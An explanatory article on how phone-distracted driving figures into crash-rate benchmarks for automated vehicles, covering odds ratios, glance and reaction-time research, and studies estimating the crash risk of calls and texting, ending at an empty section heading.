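# Distracted Driving and Phone Use as a Benchmark for Automated Driving

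## What does it mean to use distracted driving as a benchmark?

Distracted driving is driving while paying attention to something else, such as a phone. In road safety, a benchmark is a level of performance that researchers compare a car, a law or a driver against. Developers and regulators usually judge an automated car by comparing its crash record with that of human drivers, some of whom were looking at a phone when they crashed. Some researchers, regulators and companies therefore prefer a stricter benchmark, either a driver who is sober, alert and watching the road, or a list of particular mistakes that the car must not make.

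### What counts as distraction

The usual definition comes from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) describes distraction as a specific type of inattention in which drivers turn their attention from driving to some other activity. Researchers divide it into three forms, each defined in the National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving*. Visual distraction takes the eyes off the road, as when a driver glances down to see who sent a message. Manual distraction takes a hand off the wheel, as when a driver reaches for a phone under the seat. Cognitive distraction occupies the mind, as when a driver has a heated argument over a hands-free call, even with eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel.

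Many tasks involve more than one form of distraction. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving* classes texting as a combination of all three. Researchers use the term visual-manual task for anything that takes the eyes and at least one hand, such as texting, dialling or reaching for a phone.

The distinction matters because the forms do not seem to be equally dangerous. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, review conflicting findings on talking. Conversation slows drivers' reactions to hazards in simulators and on test drives, but naturalistic driving studies, which record people in their own cars for months with cameras and sensors, have found no added crash risk from phone conversations. One likely explanation is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more room or falling silent when traffic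 gets difficult. Two of the five authors work for Google, whose voice assistant the study tested, and one of them, Gregory Fitch, was also the lead author of some of the naturalistic research the paper cites.

Drowsiness and drunkenness are separate problems from distraction, even if they can lead to the same crash. A drowsy driver is inattentive without having turned to another activity, and a drunk driver may watch the road for the whole trip and still brake late. Distraction can also end within a second, when the driver puts the phone down, but sobering up takes much longer. Some cases, such as daydreaming, are hard to classify, and a driver can be drunk and texting at once. Still, removing phone use from the human crash record leaves crashes involving drunk and drowsy drivers.

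Subtracting phone use is hard because police rarely record it. In *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps on drivers' phones. The apps showed a phone in use during the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police had noted a phone in fewer than 1% of the same crashes. The app figures include any unlocked screen, even one showing a map, and they may not hold for all drivers because the drivers studied had volunteered to use the apps. A phone in use before a crash also may not have caused it.

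### Crash rates, baselines and odds ratios

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the amount of driving, usually measured in miles. Road crashes killed 44,525 people in the United States in 1976 and 39,345 in 2024. Americans drove about two and a half times as many miles in 2024, so deaths per 100 million miles fell much more sharply, from 3.35 to 1.20, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

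A car's crash rate shows whether the car is safe only when compared with another rate, called a baseline. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from a working group of university, insurance and industry researchers, uses "baseline" and "benchmark" for the same thing, and most of its advice is about making the two rates comparable. The roads must match, so a car that never leaves city streets should not be compared with a baseline that includes many motorway miles. The definition of a crash must match too. US operators of automated cars have to report collisions far too minor for a police report, while fewer than half of human drivers' crashes are reported to the police. The units must also match. A two-car collision is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and across the United States the rate of crashed vehicles is 1.8 times the rate of crashes. Comparing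 an automated fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would therefore make the fleet look much worse than it is.

An odds ratio compares the same kind of driving with and without some activity. Researchers use it because nobody knows how many miles people drive while texting, so they cannot calculate a crash rate for texting directly. Instead, they take every crash from the video of a naturalistic study, plus a random selection of short clips in which nothing happened, which are confusingly called baseline clips. They then note whether the driver was using a phone in each. The numbers below are invented.

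| | Phone in use | Phone not in use |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a crash | 15 | 95 |
| Clips of ordinary driving | 50 | 950 |

A phone is in use in 15 crashes and 50 ordinary clips, a ratio of 0.3. No phone is in use in 95 crashes and 950 ordinary clips, a ratio of 0.1. The odds ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.1, or 3. A value of 1 would mean that phone use made no difference.

The researchers kept every crash but only a small fraction of the ordinary driving, so the 15 in 65 in the first column is far higher than the real chance of crashing. This sampling inflates the odds in both columns by the same factor, which cancels out when one is divided by the other. Because real crashes are rare, an odds ratio of 3 means that a crash is about three times as likely. The phone may not be responsible for the whole difference, since people who text at the wheel may also be younger or drive faster.

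The same arithmetic can produce a crash rate for an ideal driver. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, applied it to the largest naturalistic study, which recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over about 30 million miles. Goodall's "model driver" is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Goodall calculated that model driving made up about 18.7% of the clips of ordinary driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.5 for driving in general compared with model driving. All drivers together had 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles, including low-speed bumps with no damage. Dividing that rate by 1.5 gives about 1,347 for the model driver, a third fewer.

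Attention accounts for nearly all of that gain. Drivers selected only for being attentive had 1,350 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 2,010 for drivers selected only for being sober. Sobriety looks unimportant here partly because few of the recorded miles involved alcohol, and a count of minor crashes is a poor guide to the causes of fatal ones. "Attentive" also excludes far more than phone use, since just over half of the ordinary clips contained some form of distraction.

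### Who is watching the road

Whether a person on the phone counts as a distracted driver depends on what the car is doing. SAE International, an engineers' association, sets out the standard vocabulary in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere) and assigns the human a role at each. Only three of the levels matter here.

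At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human has to supervise it constantly and step in when necessary. Someone who stops watching is still the driver and is being negligent, so texting in a Level 2 car is distracted driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rule for approving such systems, requires the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, and to stop if the driver ignores its warnings. According to the regulation, these checks cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is wandering.

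At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within set limits, for example in slow motorway traffic. The human doesn't have to watch the road, but must be ready to take over when the system asks or when something obvious breaks. Under SAE's technical definition of that role, the human can read a message but not sleep, though whether the law permits using the phone is a separate question. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, bringing the car to a safe stop if necessary, so the person inside is a passenger who can text or sleep.

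SAE International reserves the term automated driving system, or ADS, for Levels 3 to 5. A car is driverless when no human in it is responsible for driving. The choice of benchmark matters mainly for an ADS, because at Level 2 the car's safety record still includes the human driver's lapses.

### Three benchmarks

Suppose a company runs Level 4 taxis in one city. In a year they cover 100 million miles and have 200 crashes serious enough for a police report. Human drivers on the same streets in the same year have 400 such crashes per 100 million miles. In 100 of the taxis' crashes, the taxi braked too late and ran into the back of a vehicle that had slowed or stopped in plain view. Human drivers have 80 crashes of that kind over the same distance. These figures are also invented.

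The average-driver benchmark compares the fleet with everyone on the road, including people who are distracted, drunk or tired. The taxis pass it easily, with half the crashes. Published safety results mostly take this form. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), for instance, opens with Teoh and colleagues' finding that the driverless cars of Waymo, an American robotaxi company, were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Goodall objects to using the average as a target because a car that merely matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober".

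The attentive-driver benchmark compares automated vehicles with one sober, alert driver who is watching the road, instead of with all drivers. British law and UN rules use a similar standard, the "careful and competent" driver. Whether the taxis pass depends on how one applies the benchmark. Goodall's ratio of 1.5 implies that attentive humans in the city would have about 267 crashes per 100 million miles, so the taxis, with 200, still pass. The other method is to rebuild individual situations in simulation and put a computer model of an attentive driver in the taxi's place. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo does this with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. They say that no real person drives at that level, since everybody looks away sometimes. If the model braked in time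 in 90 of the 100 rear-end crashes, the taxis would fall well short of it in the situations where they crash most.

Under the failure-specific benchmark, a system must avoid particular kinds of human failure, regardless of its overall rate. Braking late for a slowing vehicle is an obvious candidate, because we expect it of a driver who has just looked up from a phone. The taxis fail this benchmark because they made the error 100 times, more often than the city's human drivers, even though some of those drivers use phones.

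In practice, developers mix these approaches. Kusano and colleagues compare Waymo's system with their attentive model separately for each group of similar situations, because good overall performance can hide poor performance in one group. Comparisons of crash types also need care, because a type can make up a larger share of the taxis' crashes than of the humans' even if the taxis have fewer of them per mile. Rear-end crashes of this kind make up half of the taxis' total and a fifth of the humans'. If the taxis had only 60 of these crashes and the same 100 crashes of other kinds, the share would still be 37.5%, higher than the humans', although the taxis would be making the mistake less often per mile than humans. Mileage is therefore needed to determine which group makes the mistake more often.

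The human average already includes people who are texting, so beating it does not by itself show that an automated fleet is safer than attentive drivers. Suppose that drivers in the city are on their phones for 5% of their miles, and that phone use triples the risk, as in the invented table. The 5% is realistic, since the National Safety Council reports that observers saw 4.5% of US drivers handling a device in 2024, which NHTSA interprets as the share doing so at an average moment of daylight. Under these assumptions, an overall rate of 400 crashes per 100 million miles splits into about 1,091 for miles on the phone and 364 for all other miles. A fleet with a rate of 380 would have 20 fewer crashes per 100 million miles than the human drivers it replaced, but 16 more than the same drivers would have if they never used their phones while driving.

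## How does a phone take a driver's attention off the road?

The tripled risk in that example was an assumption, but researchers understand fairly well how looking at a phone causes a crash. The driver glances down, the traffic ahead changes, and by the time the driver notices, there is too little road left to stop. Calls are harder to explain, because a driver on a call can look straight ahead and still miss things.

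### From the glance to the crash

At 55 mph a car covers 24.6 metres every second, so a driver who reads a message for 5 seconds travels about 123 metres, more than the length of a football pitch, without looking ahead. Shorter glances at lower speeds are dangerous too. A car braking hard from 30 mph, at 7.5 m/s², stops in about 12 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 13.4² ÷ 15). A 2-second glance at that speed adds about 27 metres, more than twice the braking distance, before the driver begins to react.

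Most glances away from the road end without incident, partly because drivers choose when to look away. An NHTSA study of car following found that drivers tend to glance away when the car ahead is not growing in their view, whatever its distance. This works unless the car ahead brakes suddenly. Some glances away from the road ahead are part of driving. Kircher, Kujala and Ahlstrom give the example of checking for crossing vehicles at a junction, and they would count failing to make such checks as distraction too.

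The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from SHRP 2, the large American naturalistic study that Goodall also used. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined the study's rear-end crashes and near-crashes frame by frame. Drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close, and did not look back until it was too late to avoid the crash. Looking away had often seemed safe because the car ahead hid a queue forming beyond it. A smaller group looked away when the gap was already closing, often in poor visibility. In other cases, the driver had watched the road throughout the last 12 seconds.

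How long a driver can safely look away depends on the time gap to the car ahead. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, and the front car brakes hard, followed later by equally hard braking from the car behind. Both need the same distance to stop, so the second car avoids the first only if its driver's total delay is shorter than the gap. With a 2-second gap, a driver who takes 1 second to react after looking up can miss up to the first second of braking and still avoid a crash. With a 1.5-second gap, that falls to half a second. The crash data fit this rough rule. Drivers almost never crashed if the gap was more than 2 seconds when their last glance began, but many followed more closely than that, and they did not seem to drop back much before looking away.

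### How a growing image triggers braking

A driver who looks up from a phone cannot measure the distance to the car ahead or its speed, but can see its image growing. Researchers call this growth looming and usually express it as the rate at which the image widens divided by its current width. If a car 1.8 metres wide is 40 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, its image spans 0.045 radians and widens by about 0.0056 radians per second. The ratio is 0.125 per second, and its inverse, 8 seconds, is the time left until the collision if nobody brakes. The driver can therefore judge the urgency from the image without knowing the car's size, speed or distance.

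In the SHRP 2 events, drivers did not react to ratios below about 0.2 per second, which corresponds to 5 seconds before a collision. Above that level, drivers reacted faster as the ratio increased. The driver in the example would react only when the gap had shrunk to 25 metres.

Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, found the same pattern in a larger set of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes. The set included 46 of the crashes from SHRP 2, along with recordings from cars, trucks and buses in commercial fleets. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after the looming reached a threshold. In more urgent situations, they began sooner and built up to full braking more quickly. Older handbook figures, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprise, are measured from when a hazard first appears, for example when brake lights come on. Markkula and colleagues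 argue that drivers are not slow in that first second or so, because the image has not yet grown enough to call for hard braking.

A driver reading a message isn't watching when the image of the car ahead starts growing fast enough to show that the gap is closing. The driver may then look up, brake hard almost at once, and still hit the car, because the second or two in which braking would have worked has passed. Some drivers never brake or steer. *Steer or Brake* (Sarkar et al., 2021) reviews an analysis of US crash data by Harb and colleagues, which found three best predictors that a driver in a rear-end crash had taken no avoiding action: distraction, physical impairment (such as tiredness or alcohol), and the speed limit. That evidence depends heavily on witnesses and skid marks, so it is weaker than video.

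Higgins, Avelar and Chrysler measured drivers' reaction times on real roads in *Effects of Distraction Type, Driver Age, and Roadway Environment on Reaction Times*. They used 249 events from SHRP 2, involving 179 drivers and including 22 crashes, all in daylight and good weather. They timed each driver from the start of the triggering event, such as the car ahead braking, to the first visible reaction. The median reaction time was 40.5% longer for drivers who were texting, browsing or doing another visual-manual task on a phone than for drivers not using one. For an adult on a motorway or a residential street, reaction time rises from about 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, and a car at 55 mph travels roughly 12 metres in the extra time.

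The extra half-second probably includes time when the driver was still looking at the phone, so it should not be read as a measure of slower reflexes. It may also be too low, since the sample left out drivers who never reacted. The increase seems to fall in a range where slower reactions make a crash more likely. In the same data, the chance of a crash was low and flat for reaction times up to about 1.5 seconds and rose after that, although 22 crashes are too few to locate the turning point precisely.

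### Why one long glance is worse than several short ones

Imagine two drivers who each spend 5 seconds of a given minute looking at a phone. One takes a single 5-second glance, and the other takes five 1-second glances with a good look at the road between them. If the car ahead brakes hard at a random moment in that minute, both drivers have the same 5 in 60 chance of looking down when it does. If they are, the first driver will stay unaware for another 2.5 seconds on average, and the second for only half a second.

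Suppose two drivers each look at a phone for 5 seconds in a minute, the first in one glance and the second in five 1-second glances, and the car ahead brakes at a random moment in that minute. With a 2-second gap and a 1-second reaction time, the first driver crashes if the braking starts during the first 4 seconds of the glance, a chance of 4 in 60. The second driver never misses more than 1 second of braking and so does not crash. With a 1.5-second gap, the chance rises to 4.5 in 60 for the first driver and 2.5 in 60 for the second, so short glances prevent a crash only if the gap is long enough.

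Real crashes show the same effect. *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (Han, Guo and Klauer, 2023) compared three measures of glances in SHRP 2 and found that the longest single glance was much more strongly associated with crashes than the total time or the share of time spent looking away. The study aimed to find a sensible setting for alarms in cars that monitor the driver's eyes, and found that risk changed most noticeably at 2.7 and 3.7 seconds. An alarm set at 2.7 seconds would sound about once every 11 minutes in ordinary driving, and one set at 3.7 seconds about once every 40 minutes. Looking away was most dangerous when turning at a junction, even though drivers took fewer long glances there.

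The National Academies also found that time spent looking away earlier in the sequence added nothing to the risk once they accounted for the period from 3 seconds to 1 second before the crash. But most crashes in their sample followed a glance of less than 2 seconds. This is consistent with Han and colleagues. A long glance is more dangerous than a short one, but drivers take so many short ones that some coincide with a car ahead braking hard.

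US design guidelines for in-car screens call for single glances under 2 seconds and a total glance time under 12 seconds per task. The 2-second limit addresses the worst glances, but many crashes would still happen with it in place. There is less direct evidence for the limit on total time, although a task that needs more glances gives the driver more chances to look away at the wrong moment.

### Eyes on the road, mind on the call

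Any effect of a hands-free call on driving has to come from the conversation itself. In 2003, Strayer, Drews and Johnston tried to isolate that effect in *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving*. In a simulator, 40 students followed a car that braked at 32 unpredictable moments. The call was already under way when the drive began, so nobody had to dial while driving. In light traffic, the call made little difference to braking. In dense traffic, it lengthened the time to brake from 933 to 1,112 milliseconds, and there were three collisions, compared with none without a call.

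In another experiment, 20 students wearing eye trackers drove through a simulated suburb past a series of billboards and then took a surprise memory test. They looked at about two-thirds of the billboards whether or not they were talking on the phone. They recognised 50% of the billboards they had looked at while not on the phone, but only 24% of those they had looked at while talking. Looking directly at something without taking it in is usually called inattentional blindness.

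A driver who later forgets a billboard may still have seen it at the time, and findings about billboards may not apply to hazards. Strayer and colleagues tried to address the first problem with a test that did not rely on conscious memory. Thirty students followed a moving target with a joystick while words flashed on it, then identified words as they slowly emerged from a pattern of dots. People do this faster for words they have recently seen. The students identified words shown without a call 138 milliseconds faster than new words, and words shown during a call 76 milliseconds faster. This suggests that the call impaired how well they saw the words as well as how well they remembered them, though the effect was small and tracking a target with a joystick is very different from driving.

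The same laboratory's best-known result came three years later. In *A Comparison of the Cell Phone Driver and the Drunk Driver*, Strayer, Drews and Crouch tested 40 adults aged 22 to 34 who drove normally, on a hand-held call, on a hands-free call, and after drinking enough vodka and orange juice to reach 0.08% blood alcohol, the usual American legal limit. The two kinds of call had similar effects, so the researchers combined their results.

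| | Normal driving | On a call | At 0.08% alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to brake (milliseconds) | 777 | 849 | 779 |
| Average distance to the car ahead (metres) | 27.4 | 28.4 | 26.0 |
| Braking force (% of maximum) | 56.7 | 55.5 | 69.8 |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The University of Utah's press release, *Drivers on cell phones are as bad as drunks* (2006), quoted Strayer as saying that the level of impairment was very similar. The experiment supports a narrower claim. Three collisions are too few to rank phone use against drunk driving, and on collisions alone, driving at the legal limit would look as safe as driving sober, which it isn't. The drinkers were also well rested and drove in the morning, whereas most fatal drunk-driving crashes happen at night and involve drivers who average about twice the legal limit.

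Drivers on the phone reacted late, while drivers who had been drinking followed closely, braked hard and got within 4 seconds of a collision twice as often as when sober. A benchmark built around late reaction would catch the phone users but miss the drinkers.

Drivers on calls partly compensate for their slower reactions by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the gap must grow by the distance the car travels during the extra delay to keep them as safe. At 55 mph, the 179-millisecond delay in dense traffic adds about 4.4 metres, and those drivers left an extra 3.5 metres. In the alcohol experiment, the 72-millisecond delay added about 1.7 metres. Drivers on the phone left 1 metre more, a difference small enough to be chance, and drove nearly 2 mph slower. The longer gap therefore made up for more than half of the added distance in each case, but not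 all of it. The gap also varied more during calls, and a longer average is little help if the car ahead brakes when the gap happens to be short.

In *Text Messaging During Simulated Driving*, Drews, Yazdani and colleagues (2009) had one friend from each of 20 pairs drive a simulator while planning an evening out with the other by text. Texting drivers left a longer average gap to the car ahead, 34.3 metres instead of 29.1, but their shortest gap fell from 9.0 to 6.8 metres. They took about 1.0 second to brake when not handling the phone, 1.3 seconds when typing and 1.6 seconds when reading, although the last figure comes from only about one braking event per driver. Six of the seven collisions happened on the texting drives.

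Calls lengthened nearly all reaction times by about 10%, while texting lengthened the quickest by about 15% and the slowest by between 30% and 45%. Drews and colleagues conclude that people on a call share their attention between talking and driving, while people who text switch back and forth between texting and driving. That fits the glance evidence, since a texting driver's reaction depends mostly on whether the driver is looking up or down when the car ahead brakes.

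### Talking to a voice assistant

Drivers can now hold conversations with AI voice assistants as well as with people. Monk and colleagues tested Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant built on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. They recruited 32 drivers aged 18 to 60, aiming for a final group of 24, and had them drive on public roads in Maryland with speed limits of up to 45 mph. While following directions on the car's screen throughout, the drivers also made hands-free calls, asked the assistant single questions, held longer conversations with it, and did a deliberately hard task that combined sums with memorising words.

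To measure mental load, the researchers fixed a small buzzer to each driver's collarbone. It went off every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver had to press a switch worn on a finger. Responses that took more than 2.5 seconds counted as misses.

| | Buzzes missed | Average glance at the screen | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 29% | 0.58 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43% | 0.60 s | 9.8 s |
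| Single question to the assistant | 45% | 0.70 s | 3.9 s |
| Longer conversation with the assistant | 43% | 0.63 s | 7.4 s |
| Sums and memory task | 52% | 0.48 s | 19.1 s |

The assistant was about as demanding as a phone call, and the load did not grow as the conversation went on. Average glances stayed well below 2 seconds. Drivers doing the memory task (bottom row) took the shortest glances at the screen and watched the road for the longest stretches. A camera that tracked only their eyes would have rated them the most attentive, but they missed the most buzzes.

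Monk and colleagues argue that their results support using such assistants in cars because the assistant is no more demanding than a hands-free call, and hands-free calls have not raised crash risk in real driving. The comparison with hands-free calls is weaker than it looks. They acknowledge that the buzzer test is poor at separating moderately difficult tasks, so two tasks can look equally demanding when they are not. They also replaced drives in unusually difficult traffic with practice runs, which removed some of the moments when distraction would matter most. The participants already used voice assistants at least three times a week, so a beginner might find the assistant more demanding. After a single question, drivers looked at the road for an average of only 3.9 seconds between glances away from it, less than the 6 seconds the researchers treat as enough to regain a full picture of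 the traffic. No driver had to brake for a hazard, so the study provides no direct evidence about crashes.

### From the laboratory to the road

Laboratory experiments are good at showing cause because the same person drives with and without a call, in a balanced order, so neither recklessness nor the choice of road can explain the difference. The delays in reaction they measure are also fairly consistent. Higgins and colleagues cite a pooled analysis by Caird and colleagues of 33 studies, in which phone calls slowed reactions by a quarter of a second on average, whether the phone was hand-held or hands-free.

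The number of collisions in a simulator is much less informative. In the comparison with drunk drivers, 40 people each drove for half an hour on the phone at about 54 mph. Together they covered nearly 1,100 miles and had three collisions, or about one every 360 miles. By Goodall's figures, American drivers crash about once every 50,000 miles, even counting low-speed bumps. The car ahead in the simulator braked 32 times in 15 minutes, and the drivers had to keep talking regardless of traffic. On a real road, they could have waited for a quieter stretch to make the call.

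Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance*, recorded 204 people in their own cars for an average of 31 days and matched the video with their phone records. Texting, dialling and other visual-manual tasks took drivers' eyes off the road and were associated with more crashes, near-crashes and milder conflicts. Talking did neither, and people talking on a hand-held phone looked away from the road less than usual. Hands-free calls often involved picking up the phone anyway, so a hands-free kit did not always keep the driver's eyes on the road. The study recruited only people who said they talked on the phone while driving at least once a day. They may be better at it than others, although Strayer and colleagues found no sign in the simulator that practice helped.

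None of the rear-end crashes that the National Academies examined happened during a phone conversation. They favor the explanation that drivers on a call glance mostly at mirrors and other traffic. Drivers tend to time these glances to what is happening around them, and to keep their eyes closer to the road ahead than when they look at a phone. A call may also replace something worse, such as texting. Both explanations depend on what drivers would otherwise be doing, which a simulator study that assigns every task cannot show.

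Braking for a looming car is close to automatic, which may be why conversation interferes with it so little on the road. Noticing a red light or deciding what to do at a junction takes more thought, and the National Academies warn that mental load could raise the risk in those situations even if it does not in rear-end crashes. The crashes in their sample were also mostly minor, so the reassuring result for calls may not hold for fatal crashes.

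## How much does phone use raise a driver's crash risk?

Texting or otherwise handling a phone makes a crash roughly two to six times as likely while the driver is doing it, according to an IIHS research overview. The tripled risk in the earlier invented example falls within that range. Estimates for talking vary far more, from a tenth of the normal risk to over four times as high, and researchers have argued about them since the 1990s. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted as a crash and which moments of ordinary driving they compared crashes with.

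Most estimates below are followed by a 95% confidence interval in brackets, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data. For example, an odds ratio of 2.2 (1.1 to 4.6) for texting means that texting might raise the risk by as little as a tenth or more than quadruple it. If the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no effect, but they may also be consistent with a large effect that the study was too small to detect.

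### Studies of phone records

An influential early estimate came from *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (Redelmeier and Tibshirani, 1997), which studied 699 drivers in Toronto who had cell phones and had been in a collision that caused substantial damage but no injury. It used a case-crossover design, which compares each driver just before the crash with the same driver at another time. Age, skill and general recklessness cannot distort the result, because they are the same both times.

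The researchers checked phone bills for the 10 minutes before each collision and for the same 10 minutes on the previous day. Before the collision, 170 drivers had used the phone, compared with 37 on the previous day, and 13 drivers had used it in both periods. The comparison excludes drivers who used the phone in both periods or in neither, because their phone use did not differ between the two. That leaves 157 drivers who used the phone only before the collision and 24 who used it only on the previous day, a ratio of 6.5.

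The ratio of 6.5 is too high if some drivers were not in their cars the previous day and so used the phone less. In a pilot survey of 100 people, 35% had not been driving at the time in question. Redelmeier and Tibshirani therefore divided 6.5 by about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65) to get 4.3 (3.0 to 6.5).

McEvoy, Stevenson and colleagues (2005), in *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance*, used the same design in Perth, Australia, with 456 drivers who had gone to hospital after a crash. They compared phone use shortly before the crash with phone use at the same time of day one, three and seven days earlier, keeping only the periods when the driver remembered driving. Drivers had used a phone shortly before 9% of the crashes and during 3% of the comparison periods. The odds ratio was 4.1 (2.2 to 7.7). These crashes were more serious than the Toronto ones, since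 almost all the drivers had at least a mild injury, but the researchers left out fatal crashes.

Neither team found that hands-free phones were safer. In Toronto, the estimate was 5.9 (2.9 to 24.0) for hands-free phones and 3.9 (2.7 to 6.1) for hand-held ones. In Perth, it was 3.8 (1.8 to 8.0) for hands-free and 4.9 (1.6 to 15.5) for hand-held. These intervals are too wide to rule out a real difference in either direction. McEvoy and colleagues classed a call as hands-free if the car contained a hands-free device, without knowing whether the driver had used it on that trip.

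Phone bills give the exact time of a call, but the exact time of a crash is often unknown. About half of the Perth drivers used their phones soon after crashing, so an error of a few minutes could make a call after the crash appear to have come before it. Both teams guarded against this, mainly by using the earliest recorded time for each crash. In Toronto, the risk estimate was much the same for the 231 collisions with a well-established time (4.0) as for the rest (4.5).

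The Toronto estimate was also about the same whether the researchers counted calls in the last minute before the collision (4.7), the last 5 minutes (4.8) or the last 15 (4.3). The average call lasted 2.3 minutes, so many of the calls in a 15-minute window would have ended before the collision. If the danger ended with the call, the longest window should have given a much lower figure. Either the crash times were less accurate than they seemed, or something that lasted longer than the call contributed. Redelmeier and Tibshirani suggest emotional stress, which could make people phone more and drive worse.

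The most serious doubt is whether drivers were on the road in the comparison periods. Owens, Dingus and colleagues (2018), in *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*, checked this with continuous video from SHRP 2. In only 84 of 900 cases (9%) had the same driver been driving within 10 minutes of the same time on the previous day, while the Toronto team assumed 65%. Multiplying Toronto's uncorrected estimate of 6.5 by 9% gives about 0.6, which would mean that phoning lowers crash risk. Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, gives almost the same figure, 0.61 (0.38 to 0.98), after adjusting for people who drove for only part of the comparison period. Young also reduces the Perth estimate to 0.64 (0.32 to 1.27).

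Multiplying by 9% is right only if people hardly ever phoned when they were not driving. Phone bills include calls from home or the office, and those calls raise the comparison figure too. If people phoned as often out of the car as in it, no correction would be needed. Redelmeier and Tibshirani also tried using, as the comparison day, whichever of the previous three days had the most phone activity at that hour. This should have worked against finding an effect, yet they still found a clearly higher risk with phone use. McEvoy's team and others answered Young's criticism in letters to *Epidemiology*. Young has since suggested settling the matter by releasing the phone records that some SHRP 2 drivers allowed the study to collect, so that researchers can compare them with the video.

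### Studies using cameras

Video shows whether a person was driving and what their hands were doing in the last few seconds before a crash. But crashes are rare, and early naturalistic studies recorded so few that researchers also counted near-crashes, in which someone has to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision.

Klauer, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Distracted driving and risk of road crashes among novice and experienced drivers*, studied 42 newly licensed drivers aged 16 or 17 and 109 more experienced adults. The novices had 167 crashes and near-crashes. Their odds ratio for a crash or near-crash was 8.3 (confidence interval 2.8 to 24.4) when dialling, 7.1 (2.6 to 18.8) when reaching for a phone and 3.9 (1.6 to 9.3) when texting. The adults had 518 crashes and near-crashes and an odds ratio of 2.5 (1.4 to 4.5) when dialling. This interval overlaps the novices', so inexperience may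 not explain the whole gap. The researchers did not assess texting among the adults. Novices who reached for something other than a phone had an odds ratio of 8.0, about as high as for dialling.

SHRP 2 recorded enough crashes for researchers to leave out near-crashes. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* summarises the best-known analysis, published by Dingus and colleagues in 2016. They compared 905 crashes, most of them minor, with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. The odds ratio was 3.6 (2.9 to 4.5) for any hand-held phone use and 6.1 (4.5 to 8.2) for texting alone.

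Young found that drivers had made an error, such as speeding, in 141 of the 235 model-driving crashes and in 8% of the ordinary clips. Goodall's "model driver", described earlier, meets a stricter standard because that driver is also cautious.

In IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015), Kidd and McCartt tested how the definition of a crash affects the measured risk of phone use. Of the 1,465 SHRP 2 crashes they examined, 42% were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb. When these were included, talking on a phone did not clearly raise crash risk. When they were excluded, talking did raise it, and handling a phone raised it about fivefold. Counting these mostly harmless strikes as crashes probably makes the effect of phone use on more serious crashes look smaller.

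Owens and colleagues then applied the case-crossover design to data from the same study. For each crash, they looked for up to four clips of the same driver in the previous three months, at a similar time of day and speed, in similar weather, light and traffic, and on a similar kind of road. They found 1,749 matching clips for 566 crashes. The odds ratio for visual-manual phone tasks was 1.8 (1.0 to 3.3), about half the figure that Dingus and colleagues gave for all hand-held use. For texting, it was 2.2 (1.1 to 4.6). Another 182 crashes had no matching clip, often because they happened at times or on roads that were unusual for the driver, so the results may not hold for unfamiliar conditions.

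| Study | Drivers | What counted as a crash | Odds ratio or relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Tibshirani | 699 in Toronto | Collision with damage but no injury | Any call: 4.3 (3.0 to 6.5) |
| McEvoy and colleagues | 456 in Perth | Crash followed by a hospital visit | Any phone use: 4.1 (2.2 to 7.7) |
| Klauer and colleagues, novices | 42 in the US | Crash or near-crash | Dialling: 8.3 (2.8 to 24.4) |
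| Klauer and colleagues, adults | 109 in the US | Crash or near-crash | Dialling: 2.5 (1.4 to 4.5) |
| Dingus and colleagues | Over 3,500 in SHRP 2 | 905 crashes, without tyre strikes | Texting: 6.1 (4.5 to 8.2) |
| Owens and colleagues | SHRP 2 drivers in 566 crashes | Crashes, without tyre strikes | Texting: 2.2 (1.1 to 4.6) |

A recent simulator study, *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles*, still cites a risk figure of 6.1 for texting, although the matched estimate from the same data source is about a third of that.

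### Why the estimates differ

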